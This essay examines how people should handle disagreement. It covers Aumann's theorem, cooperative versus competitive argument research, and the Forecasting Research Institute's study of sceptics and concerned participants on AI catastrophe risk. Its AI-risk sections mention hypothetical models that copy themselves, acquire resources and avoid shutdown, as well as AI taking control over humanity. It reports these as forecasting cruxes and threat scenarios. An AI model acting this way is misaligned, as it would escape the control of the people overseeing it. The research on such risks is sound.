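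A rival list on the EA Forum, *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*, begins with supporting accurate beliefs and good ways of reaching them. It advises against winning arguments with "symmetric weapons", which work about equally well whether you are right or wrong. This rules out persuading people without calculating, as in the physics example, but would allow a rude objection that is correct.

### What Aumann's theorem proves

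Davis relies on a theorem that the mathematician Robert Aumann published in 1976. Two people start with a common prior, meaning that they assign the same probabilities before seeing any evidence. Each then learns something different and updates by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that their new credences in a claim must be equal if those credences are common knowledge, meaning that each person knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

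The proof is short. Let M be the set of all situations compatible with what is common knowledge between Ruth and Daniel. Ruth's credence is common knowledge, so it is the same number whichever situation in M is the real one. Her credence given M alone is an average of identical numbers, so it is that number too. The same goes for Daniel. Since they share a prior,

Ruth's credence = P(claim | M) = Daniel's credence.

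Davis uses a bus stop to illustrate how people can converge without trying to. Suppose you know only that a bus comes every half-hour, and I have just read that the next one is due in six minutes. When I tell you, you adopt my belief at once, and neither of us thinks of it as a disagreement. If you had read a different timetable that says twenty minutes, we would both conclude that one timetable is out of date and split our credence between six and twenty.

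The theorem doesn't guarantee that the shared credence reflects all the evidence the two people have. Suppose Ruth and Daniel each toss a fair coin and look only at their own. Whatever Ruth sees, her credence that the coins match should be 50%, and so should Daniel's. Both know this, so they agree, and telling each other their credences would teach them nothing new. If they told each other what they had seen, they would know whether the coins match. People who want the truth therefore have to share their evidence even when their credences already agree.

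Real people also seldom meet the conditions of Aumann's theorem. They start from different assumptions, even about what counts as evidence, and rarely know each other's exact credences. LessWrong's *Disagreement* page suggests that rationalists have lost interest in the theorem because people would have to exchange too much background information, and have turned to methods like double crux. Davis's critics add that Aumann described an end state but gave no practical way to reach it. One of them knew of only one paper claiming that agreement is efficient, and calculated that its method would take 236,864 steps to give two people an even chance of getting within 50 points of each other.

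Davis infers from the theorem that at least one person in a typical dispute is behaving as if they had some goal other than the truth, because ideal reasoners would settle their differences quickly, while real people go on disagreeing in predictable ways. He includes unconscious bias in this behavior, as well as lying. But Ruth and Daniel could be at 80% and 40% just because they have visited different schools and haven't had time to describe them all. Commenters also mentioned that honest people may have to keep evidence secret or may use words differently. An honest person who wrongly thinks you are lying won't converge with you either.

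### Jade and Ruby

Sabien returned to the subject in *Truth or Dare*, an essay about how expecting trust or exploitation can bring it about. He writes that he meets more people whose relationships have been nearly all terrible or nearly all lovely than people with an even mixture. He also writes that Davis's advice suits a world of liars and thieves and would prevent people from building anything better.

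Davis answered on 27 January 2026 with an example about two people looking at grey objects. Jade wrongly sees 20% of them as green, and Ruby wrongly sees 20% as red. They quarrel, and someone advises them to trust each other more. Each tries to see things the other's way, and they end up agreeing that 20% are green and 20% are red, which makes them happier but leaves each further from the truth than before.

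The result depends on what "seeing things the other's way" means. For 100 objects, the possibilities are:

| What they do | Green | Red | Total wrongly coloured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade alone | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Ruby alone | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Each accepts the colours the other sees | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| They average their two estimates | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Each accepts the other's denials | 0 | 0 | 0 |

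Ordinary compromise leaves Ruby and Jade no better off, and deferring to each other could make them completely right or twice as wrong. Davis expects them to end up twice as wrong, because Ruby cares about red and will insist that Jade make an effort only when Jade denies that something is red. Jade will do the same for green.

They would do much better by comparing what they see for each object, if they knew about their biases. In Davis's set-up, neither ever mistakes a coloured object for a grey one, so if either sees grey, the object is grey. If their mistakes are independent, both will see a colour on only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the objects, and they can check those four against a colour chart. Telling people about your biases is on Tsipursky's list, and here it would solve almost the whole problem. But it only works for biases you know you have, and Jade doesn't know that she sees grey objects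 as green.

The example therefore refutes compromise about beliefs, which Sabien had already warned against. Davis recommends fetching the colour chart, which Sabien's guideline allows. Davis anticipates this reply and accepts that nobody intends the 20% and 20% result, but he thinks people will naturally get it if they treat a disagreement about facts like a quarrel between friends. An invented example can't establish that people behave this way.

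Cooperation could plausibly lead people to agree without finding the truth. Davis notes that "you have a point about X, but I was right about Y" may accurately summarize a discussion, or may result from a trade in which each person gave up one belief to keep another. Ruth and Daniel can reasonably split $10,000 between tutors and meals, but compromising on how long tutoring gains last won't change how long they actually last. If Ruth concedes that the trial was weak, she should ask herself whether she would have done so if Daniel had conceded nothing.

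Davis compares believing an honest person to believing a barometer, which involves no favours on either side. A commenter objected that reporting your beliefs honestly is already cooperation, because in an adversarial game you would hide what you know or try to deceive the other player. This seems right, since people, unlike barometers, can choose to withhold what they know. Davis ends by asking readers to think his argument through and tell him what he got wrong, and the same commenter said this already felt pretty cooperative.

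### Experiments on cooperative and competitive argument

The most direct experiments are by Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Social Interaction on Intuitions of Objectivity and Subjectivity*. They paired 130 people online who disagreed about subjects such as abortion and same-sex marriage. Each pair had three four-minute text chats. The researchers told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that each person should outperform the other, and told the rest that it was highly cooperative and that each should learn as much as possible from the other.

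After each chat, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that, since people hold opposite views on the issue, at least one side must be wrong. The cooperative group averaged 3.39 and the competitive group 4.24, a gap half as large as the typical spread between individuals (d = 0.50). Another 100 people who rated the topics without talking to anyone averaged 4.44, close to the competitive group. So cooperation seems to have made people less inclined to think the question had a right answer, while competition had little effect.

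The effect was smaller when people only wrote an essay for an exchange that never took place (213 people, d = 0.30). It also appeared when Fisher and colleagues asked directly whether there was an objectively true answer (250 people, d = 0.32), and when they promised to store the ratings anonymously (250 people, d = 0.38). Imagining an opponent's answers had no effect. Among 199 people, those who did so averaged 4.48 and those who didn't averaged 4.47.

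This is uncomfortable for anyone who recommends cooperation as a way to find the truth. Raemon's preconditions for double crux include believing that the question has a true answer, and a cooperative attitude weakened that belief in these experiments. But the experiments didn't measure accuracy, and most of the topics depend largely on values, so it may be reasonable to doubt that they have one right answer. In the essay experiment, both groups were also equally confident in their own views. The instruction was to learn from the other person, which isn't quite the same as working out together who is right. A fairer test of Sabien's guideline would use his wording and a question with a known answer.

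Competition may also have benefits. Fisher and colleagues cite unpublished work by Fisher and Keil in which people arguing to win looked for more knowledgeable opponents and produced better arguments. That work also found that people are more inclined to argue to learn in private and to argue to win in public, where Sabien and Davis conducted most of their dispute.

Research on "constructive controversy" combines cooperation with debate. Johnson, Johnson and Smith (2000), in *Constructive Controversy*, present intellectual conflict as a way of educating people. In the usual procedure, a group of four divides into pairs, and each pair prepares and argues for an assigned position. The pairs criticize each other's arguments and defend their own. Then they swap sides and argue for the opposite position as forcefully as they can. Finally, they drop their roles and try to reach a conclusion that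 everyone accepts. The group shares a goal, but because its members have to debate first, they can't reach agreement just by being accommodating.

One classroom experiment compared controversy groups with debate groups, in which each student represented a side against the other three members, and with students working alone. The controversy groups searched most actively for information, and they reconsidered their positions and changed their attitudes the most. They also liked the subject more. These results don't show that their attitudes changed in the right direction. A 2009 meta-analysis by Johnson and Johnson also found that controversy led to higher achievement and better reasoning. Achievement is closer to accuracy than attitude change is, but mastering a lesson differs from settling a question that nobody in the room can answer.

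Dean Tjosvold and colleagues studied the same idea in workplaces, mainly through surveys, interviews and experiments that didn't use the full procedure. They found that constructive controversy made people more curious and more willing to explore and combine other people's ideas. More recently, psychologists in Switzerland and Germany had 116 students in 29 teams follow the procedure to decide whether an organisation should trust its staff over working hours or make them use time clocks. Students who usually avoided conflict and those who scored low on collaboration and compromise reported particularly large gains in learning. If that holds up, the procedure may be especially useful for people who wouldn't respond well to a general appeal to collaborate. But the students judged their own learning, and every team used the procedure, so there was no debating group to compare them with.

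Work on group decisions comes closer to measuring whether people get things right. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) cite research by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey in which teams whose members disagreed before the discussion made better decisions than teams whose members agreed. They also cite a review by Schwenk, who found that people made better judgments after hearing a devil's advocate. This supports Davis's view that a discussion needs people who think the others are wrong. But De Dreu and Weingart add that the benefit of disagreement breaks down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. That is a better reason for Sabien's extra chances than the hope of converging. Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey compared teams that disagreed with teams that didn't, so their research doesn't show whether asking the disagreeing teams to cooperate would have improved their decisions further.

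## What happened when people who disagree about AI risk tried it?

Ruth and Daniel could look for a follow-up study, but people who disagree about whether AI will destroy humanity have nothing similar to look up. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, brought together 22 people who disagreed about this and asked them to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. The participants had a shared task and moderators, were paid for their time, and were told to look for cruxes, which is much of what Tsipursky and Sabien recommend.

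FRI called the project an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people who disagree, designed to test or locate their disagreement. It is usually a way of settling scientific disputes. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe opposing scientists designing decisive tests together. Each side shows that it can state the other's view fairly, and both agree beforehand which results should change their views. But no experiment in 2023 could show what AI will do by 2100, so FRI's participants looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds.

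### The tournament and the study

The project followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which FRI ran from June to October 2022. In the tournament, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and had incentives both to be accurate and to persuade each other. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before, or that a few months of discussion, split with a dozen other topics, wasn't enough.

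So FRI tried again with fewer people and one topic. It recruited 11 sceptics from the tournament, including nine superforecasters. All 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their forecasts well. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, and FRI expected each of them to give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. It found many of them through Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. "Catastrophe" meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or almost no world economy.

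Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most attended question sessions with outside experts. Everyone argued on a private forum, where moderators stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes.

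### Who moved?

The median sceptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether they moved up or down depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six gave the public and political response to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments were starting to pay attention. One of the six credited the discussions, going from 65% to 55% because they now gave more weight to AI taking control without killing everyone. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. One of the five went from 0.4% to 1.1%, partly out of concern about the period when AI would be gaining control over people but would not yet be clearly superior.

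### How can a forecasting question be a crux?

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance that some warning event will happen by 2030. If it happened, they would move to 30%. Their present 10% has to equal the average of where they might end up, so they must drop to 5% if the event doesn't happen:

0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%.

They should therefore expect the answer to move them by 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points, in one direction or the other. By this measure, a question can be more or less of a crux, which answers part of Lewis's complaint that a belief resting on many considerations has no crux.

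One sceptic applied this kind of reasoning to their own forecast. They thought there was about an even chance that events in the next seven years would change it, and that any change would almost certainly be upwards. Then they realised that their forecast must already be too low, and multiplied it by ten. (It was still only 0.00001%.)

FRI measured shifts on a logarithmic scale, since a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. If *u* is a person's credence in catastrophe now and *v* is their credence after learning the answer to a question, the value of that answer is

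*v* log(*v*/*u*) + (1 − *v*) log((1 − *v*)/(1 − *u*)).

The question's "value of information" is the average of this over the answers yes and no, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. To make the result easier to interpret, FRI compared it with the value of a crystal ball that shows whether the catastrophe happens. The example question has about 14% of the crystal ball's value.

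The real questions did worse. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 questions and hour-long forecasts on four. Each participant's most informative question was worth a median of 5.3% of a crystal ball among the concerned and 9.5% among the sceptics. Some popular subjects were nearly useless. The median person on either side would learn nothing from whether the American economy grew by 4% a year until 2030, or from whether the US government required testing of AI systems.

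### The strongest cruxes

Of the questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for each side was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Sceptics would learn most if superforecasters became more worried, and concerned participants would learn most if well-known alignment researchers, who work on making AI do what people intend, became less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't change their view at all if those researchers became less worried. One sceptic explained that the researchers think so differently that if they aren't convincing now, a change of mind needn't be convincing either. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the two groups to disagree more after that question was resolved.

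The best question for bringing sceptics and concerned participants together was whether METR or a similar group would find by the end of 2030 that leading models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, while the runner-up ranked first for only seven.

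Blake and Yael, aliases for a typical pair, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If METR found the abilities, Yael would go up to 30.5% and Blake would barely move, widening the gap to about 30 points. If it didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19. Blake gave METR a 15% chance of finding them and Yael gave it 31.5%, which FRI combined into 22%. Based on that figure, they should expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or roughly 5%.

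Yael has no reason to expect even that much convergence. If the chance that METR will find anything is 31.5%, as Yael estimates, the larger and smaller gaps possible in 2030 average out to almost exactly the present one, because people with consistent beliefs can't expect new evidence to move them in a particular direction. FRI's calculation shows the pair converging only because it gives some weight to Blake's lower estimate of that chance.

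A similar constraint applies to the sceptics. Someone at 0.1% can't give themselves more than a 10% chance of ever reaching 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. The METR finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, to 1%, but the median sceptic gave that finding only a 1% chance. So a study that ranks questions by the expected change in people's estimates will make very confident people look immovable, even if they would respond strongly to a surprise.

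It is also unclear how well people could predict what would change their minds. FRI asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI. When the concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question, their median estimate of catastrophe if the disasters happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, their median was 17%, lower than their starting estimate. Concerned participants also often said that new AI policies wouldn't change their estimates much, but three of them then lowered their estimates because politicians had started to take AI seriously. Double crux also requires people to predict their own reactions, and these participants had far more practice with probabilities than most people.

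A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's LessWrong post found some of the definitions in the questions confusing. The commenter also thought that one of the METR criteria would be much harder to meet than the others for models that run on specialised hardware.

### What did they agree on?

The two groups turned out to agree much more about the next thousand years than about this century. A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes, and FRI surveyed everyone on the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make life miserable for the typical person. The median answers were:

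| When one of these outcomes first happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(Medians needn't add up to 100%.) The sceptics gave about a 30% chance of something terrible, against 40% for the concerned group, and several of them objected to the idea that they weren't worried. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (80,000 Hours, 2024) highlighted this as one of the more thought-provoking findings.

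Both groups also gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

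This was probably the project's most useful result, because the figures for 2100 alone would have suggested that the sceptics considered AI harmless. But the two groups agree less than the totals suggest, because the list combines very different disasters. When FRI asked only about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were 32% and 1%.

### Why did they move so little?

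The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) first answer is that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. In a final survey, participants gave the best arguments for both sides, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate evidence" in their summary and "strong evidence" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems closer, because FRI compared the lists itself and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't. A commenter on FRI's EA Forum summary noticed that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's list left out its first argument, that many things have to go right for humanity to survive.

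That omission may be central to the dispute. One concerned participant observed that sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned people list the things that must go right for it to survive. With invented numbers, four necessary steps to disaster at 20% each give 0.2⁴ = 0.16%. Three necessary steps to safety at 90% each give 0.9³ ≈ 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of disaster. None of the inputs looks extreme, but the results are close to the two groups' medians. On this account, the groups disagree about what happens by default, and no single event before 2030 is likely to settle that.

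The groups also had different standards of proof. Sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. Concerned participants thought that past rates of change were a poor guide to something unprecedented, and that a more intelligent species has often harmed others. On the EA Forum, one commenter suggested that people who predict a break with history have to rely on theory, whatever their temperament. Another replied that this doesn't make their arguments more reliable, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records strongly suggests an argument isn't good enough. I think the second commenter has a point, but it would be stronger if those records covered more than a few years ahead, because FRI knows of no evidence that anyone forecasts technology well over many decades.

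Some of the gap may come from having to express ignorance as a single number. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes a die with a star on one face that you have seen and possibly on three others that you haven't. You could reasonably answer 1/6 if someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, and 4/6 if they ask whether you could roll one. Perhaps a sceptic and a concerned person sometimes know the same things but give different numbers, because the sceptic counts only demonstrated dangers and the concerned person counts every danger not yet ruled out. FRI's study can't show how often this happened.

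A simpler explanation is how FRI chose its participants. The sceptics had already been through a tournament that rewarded persuasion and had still put the risk of extinction below 1%. FRI chose the concerned participants because it expected them to put the risk above 10%. People who could easily be moved by a few weeks of argument would have been less likely to make either list. Participants may also have had too little time, since 31 hours is less than a week's work and many of them had held their views for years. FRI has suggested trying again with longer projects and in-person meetings. The study had no comparison group that debated or worked alone, so it can't show whether cooperation moved people more or less than an argument would have.

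The participants also had little new evidence to respond to, which is unusual for an adversarial collaboration. But scientists who run joint experiments don't often give up their theories either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% said nobody's had, and 41% said it was complicated. None said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

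They still valued the experience. Most rated the research above their other work, 27 of the 29 would do it again, and the most common level of personal conflict was none. Several said that they had learned when each side's theory held. One arbiter thought that both sides had perhaps been exaggerating beforehand. The scholars' advice was to choose an open-minded opponent, appoint an arbiter whom both sides trust, and write down in advance what each result would mean. (These are probably the happier cases. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and nobody who had abandoned a project replied. Tetlock also worked on FRI's study.)

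### What has happened since?

Most of FRI's questions run until 2030, and some of the answers will matter little to the dispute. One question asks whether AI will be responsible for solving one of a short list of famous mathematical problems. A panel will decide whether the key ideas came from AI. The median sceptic put the chance of a yes at 20%, and the median concerned participant put it at 10%. But neither answer would change the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, and a yes would make the concerned group only slightly less worried.

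The 2022 tournament included questions with earlier deadlines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored well above expectations on three standard tests and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most. Superforecasters had expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

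This should make the sceptics less confident that AI will advance slowly, and their date of 2450 depends partly on that. It is less relevant to their other reasons, such as the difficulty of killing everyone.

### Less structured attempts

An earlier attempt also involved the Olympiad. In late 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute began publishing long conversations between its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI will very probably kill everyone, and other alignment researchers. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether AI would improve fairly smoothly or in sudden leaps, but they struggled to find a prediction for the next few years on which they differed. Eventually, Christiano gave about an 8% chance that AI would reach the Olympiad's gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

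Yudkowsky was closer, but the result is weak evidence about the larger question. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now favour Yudkowsky's by about two to one. The conversations made the disagreement about sudden leaps much clearer but didn't resolve it.

A joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025 had a more modest aim. Some of its authors had written "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years and soon surpasses humans. The others, who expected AI to change society gradually, as electricity did, had written "AI as Normal Technology". They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that companies should be more open about what they are building. They also agreed that an AI able to do nearly everything people can do would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. Their main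 remaining disagreement was whether such an AI would arrive soon.

The statement set out common ground without requiring either side to change its forecasts. One of FRI's sceptics had similarly argued that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.
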